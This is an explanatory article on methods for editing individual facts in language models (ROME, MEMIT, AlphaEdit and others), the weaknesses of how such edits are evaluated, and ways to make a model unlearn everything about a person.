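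In one example, the team changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. In response to two different prompts, GPT-2 XL then wrote that he had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit. When two competing methods were used to change Curie's field, the model also described Millikan as a medical scientist. The team's edit didn't mention Lister or a vaccine, so an edited model may invent details that fit its new fact.

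Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models with 50 different edits. They chose ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact 1.8 times as often as they chose the text from restricted fine-tuning, but they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent. ROME also changes a fact in only one direction. Making the model name Anya when asked who works for Boeing would take a second edit, as one would expect from the reversal curse.

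### Spreading many edits over several layers

ROME writes one fact at a time, and its later edits can disturb earlier ones. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT to write thousands of facts together. If the columns of K₁ are the keys for all the new facts and the columns of R are the required changes, the update to one layer is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

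The matrix C₀ plays the same role as C in ROME but includes a constant factor that sets how much weight the old knowledge receives. ROME requires Ŵkₐ to equal vₐ exactly, whereas MEMIT balances fitting the new facts against preserving the old ones. In the two-neuron example with C₀ equal to the identity matrix, MEMIT would make only half the change to Forger's output, leaving Meta and Boeing tied at 0.5.

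MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers. In GPT-J it uses layers 3 to 8, the range that causal tracing had identified. It first finds the vector that the residual stream should contain at the last token of the name after layer 8. The difference between this vector and the current one is the gap to close. The edit to layer 3 is meant to close one sixth of the gap, the edit to layer 4 one fifth of what remains, and so on until the edit to layer 8, which is meant to close all that is left. If the gap is 6 units long and every edit succeeds, each adds 1 unit. If the edit to layer 3 adds only half a unit, the remaining gap is 5.5 units, and the target for layer 4 is 1.1. The method recomputes the activations after changing each layer, because a change to layer 3 also affects the keys in layer 4.

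After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT had a reliability of 98.9%, a generality of 88.6% and a locality of 73.7%, compared with a locality of 83.5% before editing. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on all three, no better than choosing at random between the old and new answers. Its scores had begun to fall by the 32nd edit. But for a handful of edits, ROME generalised better than MEMIT, probably because it doesn't trade off the new fact against those already stored. MEMIT took about 7.4 hours for the 10,000 edits, or less than three seconds each. Some kinds of fact were harder to change than others, and every method did poorly on the sport an athlete plays.

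MEMIT is still a common point of reference. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses it to represent all methods that first locate a fact and then edit it.

### Keeping edits away from other knowledge

MEMIT balances new facts against old ones, so a large enough batch of new facts can outweigh the old. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, instead restrict the edit to directions that preserved knowledge hardly uses. They collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and calculate the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. An eigenvector with an eigenvalue of zero is a direction that none of these keys contains. AlphaEdit builds a projection matrix P from such directions, so that ΔPK₀ = 0 for any Δ. The edited matrix therefore gives the same output as before for every preserved key:

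(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

The final update is

RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹,

where Kₚ contains the keys from earlier edits, so that new edits also avoid disturbing those. In practice eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, and AlphaEdit treats anything below 0.01 as zero. The protection is therefore approximate.

The next table applies this idea to the two-neuron example. The last column shows an update that protects Foster's key, computed without the terms that limit the update's size.

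| Person and key | Before | ROME, even sample | ROME, Foster's direction common | Projection protecting Foster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forger (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Foster (0.8, 0.6) | (1.4, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.21, 0.19) | (1.4, 0) |
| Ortega (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2.02, −1.02) | (2.33, −1.33) |

Foster's output no longer changes, but Ortega's changes more than under either version of ROME, because nothing protects his key. If the projection protected both keys, no direction would be left for the edit. Larger layers have more free directions, but each new edit uses some of them.

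Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in successive batches. AlphaEdit reached 98.9% for reliability and 94.2% for generality, while MEMIT reached about 65% on each. Locality fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT, so even AlphaEdit affected many answers about similar subjects. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only keys in the preserved sample.

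Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same scores as the original paper on the models it tested. AlphaEdit also worked well on Qwen2.5-3B, with 99.8% reliability and 80.0% locality, but reliability was only 45.3% on Gemma 2 2B. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream, and AlphaEdit doesn't account for this rescaling. The edits also failed on Phi-3, but that failure is hard to interpret because the unedited model could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones in these tests.

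Suresh and Hariharan then continued to 10,000 edits. By 5,000, reliability had dropped to between 48% and 49% on all four models. By 10,000, it had returned to 97.8% on GPT-J and 69.4% on Llama 3 8B, but it had not recovered on the other two. It would be odd for a model to regain thousands of lost facts by being given thousands more, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real. The edited models also wrote incoherent text even when their probability scores were good, and Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the editing or a bug in the code was responsible.

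### Causal tracing and the choice of layer

ROME's success looked like evidence that causal tracing had found where facts are stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether editing a fact works better at layers with a large tracing effect for that fact, as it should if tracing finds where the fact is stored.

They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J could complete correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at nine of the model's 28 layers, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. They then used ROME to edit the same fact at each of the nine layers separately. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

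(probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before).

An edit that raised "Boeing" from 0.10 to 0.91 would score 0.90.

The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success across all facts and layers, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts had their largest tracing effects outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, yet edits to those facts worked just as well.

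ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so much of the variation behind the 94.7% figure probably comes from failures at the last layer, and tracing had little left to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried four editing methods on five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. On average, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation in these tests. That left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The link between tracing and editing success was clearest when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the name, a task that closely imitates tracing but has little practical use. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of facts, and when they measured generality or locality instead.

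Meng and colleagues had found, however, that on average over many facts, ROME generalised best in the middle layers and at the last token of the name, where tracing effects were also largest. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped identify the right token and the importance of MLP layers, but they object that a trace of Anya's employer doesn't help someone choose the best layer for editing that fact. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well, in which case the exact layer shouldn't matter much within that range. The conjecture doesn't explain why edits also worked near the beginning of GPT-J and at layer 25.

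ROME's second step makes this less surprising, because it searches for whatever vector produces the new answer, whether or not the old answer was in that layer. In GPT-2 XL, restoring the output of a single MLP layer had almost no effect on the answer, yet ROME can change the answer by rewriting a single layer. The edited layer must therefore contribute much more to the new fact than it did to the old one. Hase and colleagues suggest that the new vector overrides information from other layers.

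Benz and colleagues used ROME to change Elon Musk's birthplace in GPT-2 XL from South Africa to Germany. Before the edit, "South" became the model's top prediction at layer 42 of 48. After an edit at layer 17, "Germany" was the top prediction by layer 24. If ROME had just swapped one country for another in the model's usual process, the new answer should have appeared at about the same depth as the old one. This is only one example, but the early appearance is what one would expect from a method that trains its vector to make the new answer as probable as possible.

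Researchers can therefore show that knowledge about a person is editable at a layer without showing that the model stored it there. To claim that one layer is special, they would have to show that the same method works worse at other layers, but ROME works almost equally well at most layers. Many users now skip tracing. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests edits to models' moral judgements, applied ROME at the layer a software library sets by default.

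### Fine-tuning can work better than it once seemed

Fine-tuning did poorly against other methods in most early comparisons, but its results depend heavily on how researchers do it. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) compared several methods after 3,000 CounterFact edits. One of them, LocFT-BF, is ordinary fine-tuning restricted to one MLP matrix of the kind ROME edits. It makes several passes through the full set of edits in shuffled batches.

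Each entry gives reliability, generality and locality, in per cent.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 15.4 / 3.7 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3 / 59.4 / 15.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.1 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8 / 55.8 / 1.9 | 99.6 / 55.2 / 8.1 |
| KLOD | 99.7 / 47.4 / 44.8 | 99.6 / 68.1 / 29.5 |

LocFT-BF was far more reliable than ROME or AlphaEdit, but it changed almost every answer in the locality test. Jeong and colleagues attribute these changes partly to the usual training objective, which keeps raising the probability of "Boeing" even when it is already almost certain, and doesn't control the probabilities of other words. Their method, KLOD, stops raising the new answer's probability once it reaches 85%. It also penalises changes in the relative probabilities of all other possible answers, and in the model's predictions earlier in the sentence. KLOD greatly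 improved locality, although more than half of the unrelated answers still changed. On Llama 3 8B, it also reduced generality somewhat.

AlphaEdit does much worse here than in Fang and colleagues' work, partly because the scoring is stricter. Jeong and colleagues require particular tokens to be the model's top predictions, whereas the CounterFact rule only compares the probabilities of two answers. Even the stricter scores may be too high, because the model is given the correct earlier tokens of an answer when it predicts the next one, which wouldn't happen in real use.

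The comparison also favours fine-tuning because LocFT-BF and KLOD had all 3,000 edits from the start, while AlphaEdit applied them in batches of 100 and never returned to earlier ones. A company that receives correction requests every week is in AlphaEdit's situation, unless it keeps the old requests and trains on them again.

The tests also give further reason to doubt that a fact must be edited in one particular place. Fine-tuning worked at layer 22 of Llama 3 8B, whereas Benz and colleagues made a successful ROME edit at layer 5 of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B.

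### Keeping edits in a separate memory

Another approach leaves the original weights alone and stores the edits elsewhere. GRACE keeps a list of activation patterns from edited prompts, each with a replacement output. When a new prompt produces a pattern close enough to one on the list, GRACE substitutes the stored output. SERAC keeps the edits themselves in a memory and sends relevant questions to a small second model that answers based on them.

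In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested both on Qwen3-8B. On CounterFact, GRACE scored 99.9% for reliability and almost 100% for locality, but only 2.3% for generality. It would answer "Boeing" to the exact prompt used for the edit and "Meta" to nearly any other wording. ROME and AlphaEdit had similar reliability and locality, with a generality of about 45%. SERAC's generality was 41.6%, which rose to 76.0% when its training included a little extra data. Its locality was lower, at 82.5% and 88.8%, because it sometimes applies edits to unrelated questions. Generality and locality therefore still conflict when edits are stored in a separate memory, because the method has to decide which questions each edit applies to.

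Wan and colleagues' method, MeG, adds one neuron to the model and gives it different weights for each question. For each new fact, they first find neuron weights that make the model answer correctly. They then train a second network to generate such weights from the wording of a question. Another small network estimates whether the question concerns an edited fact, and if it doesn't, the added neuron's weights are all zero. In tests with 1,024 to 10,000 edits, MeG had a better overall score than MEMIT and the other methods they compared.

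These methods are easy to reverse if a correction turns out to be wrong, because removing the memory restores the original model exactly. But the old statement about Anya remains in the original weights, so anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the memory and still get "Meta".

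## What fact edits miss and what they damage

An edit that makes a language model name a new spouse for Bill Gates can pass the standard tests of reliability, generality and locality and still leave other answers wrong. A marriage involves two people and is connected to many other facts about their families, so the model may still name Gates when asked who his former wife's husband is. The edit may also make it give the wrong birthplace for him.

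### What should change with a marriage

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call the changes that an edit implies its ripple effects. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains about 5,000 edits with test questions. In one of them, Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina, an Italian noblewoman who died centuries ago, replaces Melinda Gates as Bill Gates's spouse. Applied to this edit, their six criteria would lead to questions like these:

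| Criterion | Question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Malaspina's husband? | Bill Gates |
| Compositionality I | Where was Bill Gates's wife born? | Malaspina's birthplace |
| Compositionality II | Who is the wife of Phoebe Gates's father? | Malaspina |
| Subject aliasing | Who is married to William Henry Gates III? | Malaspina |
| Relation specificity | Where was Bill Gates born? | Seattle, as before |
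| Preservation (only for edits that add to a list, such as a fourth child) | Who are his other children? | The same three |

If an edit gives Bill Gates a new wife, his daughter Phoebe should gain a stepmother, but Melinda should remain her mother. The standard locality test covers whether everyone else's marriage stays the same. Some consequences are only likely. For example, a footballer who joins a team abroad probably moves house as well. Cohen and colleagues limit their questions to facts within two steps of the edit, because the consequences could go on almost indefinitely.

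### Questions that depend on the new fact

Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five models. The methods could change the fact itself but did poorly on most of the six criteria. Larger models handled the consequences of an edit better. Edits to frequently mentioned subjects led to more logical errors. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked best.

*SUIT* (2025), which introduces an editing method of the same name, reports scores for 100 RippleEdits edits to popular subjects, made one at a time:

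| Criterion | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 18.8% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| Compositionality I | 25.6% | 48.2% | 49.7% |
| Compositionality II | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Subject aliasing | 13.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Relation specificity | 22.0% | 59.7% | 50.0% |
| Preservation | 7.4% | 100% | 100% |

The reversal curse could explain the low scores for logical generalization, and the zeros for Compositionality II probably have a related cause. These methods write the new fact at the last token of the subject's name, but "Phoebe Gates's father" doesn't contain Bill's name. The model first has to derive his identity, and it may do so only after the edited layers. But scores of exactly 0% and 100% may also mean there were few questions of those kinds.

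*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested longer chains of facts. If a model learns that Rishi Sunak has replaced Boris Johnson as British prime minister, it should also give a new answer when asked who is married to the prime minister. Each question combines two to four facts, up to four of which are edited. The researchers kept only chains in which GPT-J could recall every original fact, and they counted a chain as correct if the model correctly answered any of three wordings of the question.

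Before editing, GPT-J correctly answered 40.5% of the multi-step questions. After ROME edits, it recalled 88.3% of the new facts but correctly answered only 7.4% of the multi-step questions that depended on them. After MEMIT edits, it recalled 96.2% of the facts and answered 7.0% of the questions. Prompting the model to reason step by step raised its scores on these questions to 19.9% for ROME and 11.8% for MEMIT. The unedited model scored about 40% with or without this prompting, so difficulty with multi-step questions can't explain most of the drop. Zhong and colleagues got much better results by storing the edits outside the model and checking each step of its reasoning against them.

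More recent methods still miss related facts that should change and damage others that should stay the same. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both effects. Averaged over five methods on GPT-J, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so, but the edits also turned right answers into wrong ones for 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit made more of the wanted changes than ROME (66.8% against 60.5%) but also did more damage (71.2% against 65.9%).

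Damage was more common when the edited layer represented the preserved facts and the edited fact similarly. This is only a correlation, but it agrees with the formula for ROME, in which a change spreads to other facts in proportion to how much their keys overlap with the edited fact's key. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) also attributes side effects mainly to similarity inside the model, which need not match the connections a person would expect. So someone who checks only Gates's relatives after the edit could miss some of the damage.

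A direct remedy is to list the consequences and edit them too. *ChainEdit* (2025) does this with logical rules, such as the rule that if A is married to B, then B is married to A. Huang and colleagues' own method, JNO, chooses the new values for a group of related facts together, while accounting for the facts it should preserve. If it can't find values that produce the right answers, it refuses the edit. On Llama 3 8B, JNO scored 72.1% for logical generalization and 72.4% for relation specificity, compared with 60.5% and 55.7% for AlphaEdit. Its reliability was three points lower, partly because it refused about 4% of the requests. Every method in this comparison also received the related facts, so the scores don't show how far a single edit spreads. This is probably why AlphaEdit scored so much higher for logical generalization here than in the SUIT tests, where it scored 21.0%.

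### Teaching an edit through a story

Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, argue that a model learns a bare statement without connecting it to what it already knows. Their method has three steps:

1. Another language model writes a short story that explains the new fact, for example how Robert Sterling became head of McDonald's.
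2. The model writes questions that need the new fact as an intermediate step, such as what the slogan of Sterling's company is.
3. One copy of the model answers these questions with the story in its prompt. A second copy, which usually doesn't see the story, learns to give the same answers.

They tested the method on Qwen3-32B with realistic changes of officials, company heads and headquarters, and with the false facts from MQuAKE. The new officials and company heads were invented, so the model did not already know them. The table gives the share of correct answers when the model reasoned step by step. The results for their own method and for direct questions come from versions trained on both written reasoning and answers.

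| Method | Realistic: new fact | Realistic: consequences | False: new fact | False: consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 17.5% | 3.6% | 35.5% | 14.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.5% | 83.5% | 99.3% | 27.1% |
| Stories with direct questions | 100% | 44.4% | 99.4% | 60.8% |
| Stories with multi-step questions | 100% | 89.8% | 97.9% | 83.0% |

The first column for AlphaEdit is striking because the same edited model recalled 96.5% of the realistic facts when it answered without reasoning. Reasoning can undo an edit, as it did when Gao and colleagues edited a model to say that Harry Kendall Thaw, an American heir of the early twentieth century, was married to the Indian film director Vishal Bhardwaj. The model recalled the marriage, described it as fictional in its reasoning, and reverted to the information it had learned before the edit. An edit that works when a model answers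 immediately may therefore fail in a model that reasons first, as many current models do.

Both the stories and the multi-step questions helped. When Gao and colleagues replaced the stories with bare facts, scores fell for every method they tested this way. The copy that saw the facts sometimes produced output saying it had to go along with the user's claim even though the claim conflicted with reality, and the second copy learned to treat the facts the same way. For realistic changes, training on answers alone worked better than training on reasoning, with 94.4% correct on consequences, but for false facts it reached only 43.6%. Correcting a real error about a person usually involves a plausible new fact, so the realistic tests are probably the better guide.

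The damage was fairly small. On questions about neighbouring facts, the version in the table scored 92.2% after the realistic edits and 87.1% after the false ones, compared with about 97% before editing. But the method requires a set of training questions for every new fact and a round of training. It also isn't designed to confine the change to one place, so its success provides little evidence about where a model stores a fact about a marriage.

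### Several corrections to one person

People who find one error about themselves may well find several. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT are bad at correcting several facts about one person because they take each fact's key from the last token of the name. A language model processes text from left to right, so the words after a name can't affect the key. "Anya Forger works for" and "Anya Forger is married to" therefore have the same key, but the two edits need different values.

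A small calculation shows what MEMIT does in this case. Let *k* be the shared key, with length 1, and let r₁ and r₂ be the changes in output needed for the employer and the spouse. If the matrix C₀, which protects old knowledge, is *c* times the identity matrix, the update to one layer gives

Δk = (r₁ + r₂) / (2 + c).

When *c* is small, this is the average of the two changes. If r₁ = (1, 0) makes the model answer "Boeing" and r₂ = (0, 1) makes it name the new husband, both questions get the change (0.5, 0.5), so each correction has half its strength. With ten corrections, each has about a tenth of its strength.

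*MEMIT-Merge* (Dong, Shen and Xia, 2025) tested MEMIT on up to 100 false facts about an invented John Smith, and on the same facts spread over 100 different people. When the facts were about different people, MEMIT succeeded almost every time. When they were all about Smith, its success rate fell sharply with only two facts and was below 50% with ten.

Their remedy is to search for one value that makes all the new answers probable at once. In the example above, (1, 1) would serve both questions at full strength. This method, MEMIT-Merge, still succeeded more than 90% of the time at batch sizes where MEMIT had fallen to about 50%. The table shows success rates with 100 facts:

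| Model | MEMIT, different people | MEMIT, one person | MEMIT-Merge, one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 30% | 55% |
| GPT-J | 100% | 27% | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99% | 38% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 31% | 67% |

A single vector apparently can't hold 100 new facts, though few people would need that many. Two other results support the explanation based on keys. MEMIT did worse when the keys in a batch were closer together, and fine-tuning, which doesn't use keys, did about equally well with one person and with many.

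Successive corrections also interfere with each other. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) made series of edits in which the first and last were about either the same subject or different ones. With ROME, MEMIT and a related method, the first edit survived much less well when the last was about the same subject. ROME sets the entire output for a key, and its second edit does nothing specifically to protect the result of the first. If someone corrects a model's information about Anya Forger's employer in March and her marriage in April, the second correction may well undo the first.

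Standard tests rarely reveal this problem. CounterFact has an average of 1.1 facts per subject, so even a test with thousands of edits seldom changes the same subject twice. Duan and colleagues built a benchmark with an average of 4.9 facts per subject. In their tests, several edits to one subject mainly interfered with each other. They did not noticeably increase the damage to similar subjects or make the model's text less fluent.

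### Letting the model answer freely

Many of the high success rates in research on editing depend on help that a model wouldn't get in real use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a test from 19,249 ordinary quiz questions, such as whom the photographer Grete Stern married (Horacio Coppola). They edited Llama 2 7B to correct its wrong answers one at a time, then asked the same questions again. Averaged over six editing methods, the edited models answered 38.5% correctly, whereas the usual way of scoring gives about 96%.

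Part of the difference comes from teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that this procedure gives the model the question together with the correct answer and has it predict every token of the answer in a single pass. Suppose the correct answer is "Horacio Coppola", with one token for each name, and the edited model would begin its answer with "Juan". The model gets the first token wrong, but teacher forcing then supplies "Horacio", so the model can easily predict "Coppola" and scores 50%, even though it would never have given that answer on its own.

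Yang and colleagues changed the scoring one step at a time, using 3,000 of their questions and Llama 3 8B. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it. WISE is a method that stores edits in added memory.

| Scoring | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% |
| Prompt includes task instructions | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% |
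| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% |
| Another model judges the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% |
| Answer runs to its natural end | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% |

For all four methods, scores fall more at the last step, when answers are no longer cut off at the length of the correct one, than when teacher forcing ends. The usual cutoff hides whatever the model writes next. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics and then kept repeating his name. Another correctly answered "April 1st" but then added a false statement. Repetition is the less serious failure, because a model that names Coppola three times has at least learned whom Stern married. Part of the fall to 38.5% therefore reflects edits that worked but left the model unable to stop.

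Several developers of editing methods have since adopted stricter tests. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) cites this criticism and treats free answers as a core measure. Jeong and colleagues kept teacher forcing for their main results but added a test with 500 free answers after 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. Each answer had to match the target exactly up to the first full stop or line break. Their method, KLOD, gave the new answer to 99.6% of the original prompts and 48.0% of the reworded ones, almost the same as its scores with teacher forcing. AlphaEdit scored 66.6% and 52.2%. So a method that scores high under teacher forcing can score about as high on free answers, at least for CounterFact's short answers and for prompts without added instructions.

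Letting the model answer freely can also reveal more damage to other knowledge. Wan and colleagues scored each method both ways after 10,000 edits. For MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, 54.9% of unrelated quiz answers stayed the same with teacher forcing, but only 10.5% did when the model answered freely.

### Hundreds and thousands of edits

It was already clear in 2022 that ROME worked poorly for long series of edits, and by 2024 several teams had reported that such series made models forget earlier edits and lose general abilities. Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 edits one at a time and let the models answer freely. Across three models, those edited with ROME or MEMIT gave the new answer at most 0.2% of the time. Fine-tuning did best, at 40.5%, but changed most unrelated answers. GRACE, which keeps its edits in a separate list, left unrelated answers unchanged but produced the new answer only about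 2% of the time.

They also followed MEMIT through five batches of 20 edits. The first batch worked well at first but got worse with each new batch, and later batches were less successful from the start. Performance can also collapse suddenly. On Qwen2.5-7B, Jeong and colleagues measured AlphaEdit's reliability at 82.1% after 500 edits, 88.1% after 1,000 and zero after 3,000.

The next table shows how some methods performed on CounterFact. The first two rows give results with teacher forcing, and the last two with freely generated answers.

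| Method and model | Edits | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000 in batches of 100 | 88.1% | 55.3% | 20.1% |
| KLOD, Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000 trained together | 99.7% | 63.5% | 34.1% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3 8B | 10,000 at once | 86.5% | 39.3% | 9.6% |
| MeG, Llama 3 8B | 10,000 at once | 98.5% | 46.1% | 61.0% |

The best methods can now make at least 10,000 corrections that work on the original wording of a question, even when the model answers freely. But with one of these methods, MeG, fewer than half of the corrections worked when the question was reworded, and about four in ten answers to unrelated questions changed. MeG was also given all 10,000 facts in advance.

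When an edit changes unrelated answers, it usually doesn't change them to the new fact. Jeong and colleagues found that KLOD left locality failures in 55.3% of Llama 3 8B's predictions. In 12.0% of the predictions, the model switched to a word from the edit's new answer, as if it had begun to give "Boeing" as other people's employer. In the other 43.2%, it switched to something else. Searching an edited model for misplaced uses of the new answer would therefore find only about a fifth of these failures.

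An edited model can still do well on general tests even when many of its answers about particular people and things have changed. Jeong and colleagues averaged scores on five tests of mathematics, general knowledge, translation and similar tasks. Llama 3 8B scored 62.1 before editing, 60.8 after 3,000 KLOD edits and 25.5 after 3,000 AlphaEdit edits. The 3,000 KLOD edits had nevertheless changed more than half of its answers in the locality test.

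Methods that keep the edits outside the model avoid most of this damage. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) describes a method that stores each new fact as a sentence. For each question, a small classifier picks out the relevant sentences and adds them to the prompt, and the method lowers the probability of the first token of the old answer. After a long series of CounterFact edits, reliability was 99.7%, generality 81.4% and locality 97.8%. On questions from RippleEdits, its generality was 96.3%, compared with 48.2% for AlphaEdit.

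## Removing everything a language model knows about a person

Unlearning a person means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned anything about them, which is a much larger change than correcting a fact. Retraining the model for each removal request would cost too much, so developers have to change the existing one, usually without knowing everything it has learned about the person.

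### Deciding what to remove

An editor who wants to correct one fact about Anya Forger needs to know only that fact, but removing her completely would require a list of everything the model can produce about her, which nobody has. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes the target set, which is all of the model's knowledge about a person, from the forget set, which is the list of examples developers use to remove it.

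Researchers tested whether a model could write its own forget set, the examples used to remove specific knowledge from it. They asked it for questions about an invented author, recorded its answers, and kept the question-answer pairs it consistently confirmed when asked to check them. They then tried to remove the model's knowledge of the author using either 20 of these pairs or the 20 pairs on which they had trained it. Their main score, forget quality, comes from a statistical test that compares the altered model with one that never learned about the author. A value near zero means the two are easy to tell apart. The removal method that did best with the training pairs scored 0.525 with them but only 0.088 with the pairs the model wrote.

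The model's own lists missed much of the target set. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, a list of 20 pairs scored 0.31 for coverage and a list of 40 scored 0.41, although the longer list took about 36 rounds of questioning instead of six. Longer lists improved forgetting, but they also damaged the model's general abilities with four of the five methods tested.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, start with only a name, such as Taylor Swift, and use the model itself to list what it should forget. They question the model repeatedly, keep the people and things that come up often, and ask about those in turn, so the person doesn't have to send the company a list of private facts. With one common removal method, a list made this way cut recall of facts about real celebrities from 68% to 33%, while a list that GPT-4 wrote from Wikipedia cut it only to 64%. But recall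 of related people and things also fell, from 69% to 40%, compared with a fall to 65% with the GPT-4 list.

Even a complete list of facts about a person wouldn't cover every way of asking about those facts. The answer to "Which artist released *Blank Space* in 2014?" is Taylor Swift, but the question doesn't mention her. Editing methods that change how the model processes a person's name may have no effect on its answer to such a question.

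### Invented authors and real celebrities

Most studies of removing a person use one of two benchmarks. One of them, TOFU, contains 200 authors invented by GPT-4, each with 20 questions and answers. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors and then try to remove some of them. They know exactly what the model learned, and they can train a second model without the removed authors for comparison. A statistical test comparing the two models gives a score called forget quality. A high score is fairly weak evidence of success, since a test with only a few questions can easily miss a real difference.

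RWKU covers 200 famous people, such as Jackie Chan, whom models learned about in ordinary training. Retraining Llama 3 without Chan would be too expensive, so there is no reference model to compare against. RWKU instead measures how well the model still answers questions about him and about closely related people and things, and how well it does on general tests. It is more realistic than TOFU, but it can only show that the model fails on the questions asked, not that everything about Chan is gone.

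Knowledge added by fine-tuning also seems more fragile. Ma and colleagues found that three of their five methods damaged the model's knowledge of other invented authors more than its ordinary knowledge. They saw no such difference when they removed knowledge of celebrities from its original training. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) avoid TOFU because tests on inserted knowledge may overestimate how well a removal withstands attempts to reverse it.

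### How the methods work

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, changing the weights so that the right answers about a person become less probable, and it has no built-in stopping point. *FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) tested it on invented actors, scoring answers by their overlap with the right ones on a scale up to 100. In a model with one billion parameters, the score for the actors to be removed fell from 79.5 to 34.7, but the score for the actors to be kept also fell, from 80.5 to 36.3. In a three-billion-parameter model, the method changed almost nothing. To protect the facts that should be kept, most versions add a second term that trains the model on those facts or penalises changes in its predictions about them.

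Negative preference optimisation (NPO) gives gradient ascent a natural place to slow down. Let r be the probability of the right answer divided by its probability in the original model. In the form that Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, use, the loss simplifies to

log(1 + r^β),

where β sets how sharply the loss depends on r. The loss falls towards zero as the answer becomes less probable, so there is less and less to gain from pushing further. If β is 1 and the answer has become ten times less probable, the push on its log-probability is only 18% as strong as at the start. In gradient ascent, the push stays the same however improbable the answer becomes.

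Refusal training teaches the model to respond to questions about the person with something like "I don't know". In-context unlearning leaves the weights unchanged and adds an instruction to the prompt to behave as if the person were unknown. It works only while the instruction is in the prompt, so it can't protect the person from someone who has their own copy of the model.

Editing methods such as MEMIT and AlphaEdit can also remove a person by changing the answer to every question about them to "unknown". This should work better than making several different corrections to one person, which weaken each other when MEMIT averages them. Because the new answers are all the same, one change could work for every prompt. But MEMIT searches for each prompt's change separately, so it may still find different changes, and their average may be too weak to produce "unknown" for any prompt.

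Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, address this problem by adding the penalty

λ|vⱼ − v̄|²,

where vⱼ is the new activation vector for prompt j, v̄ is the average of the vectors already found for earlier prompts, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The search then favours vectors that are close to each other. Their method, CAE, takes facts about the person from Wikidata, rewords them, and selects a varied set of prompts. About 70 were enough for one person.

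### One hundred public figures

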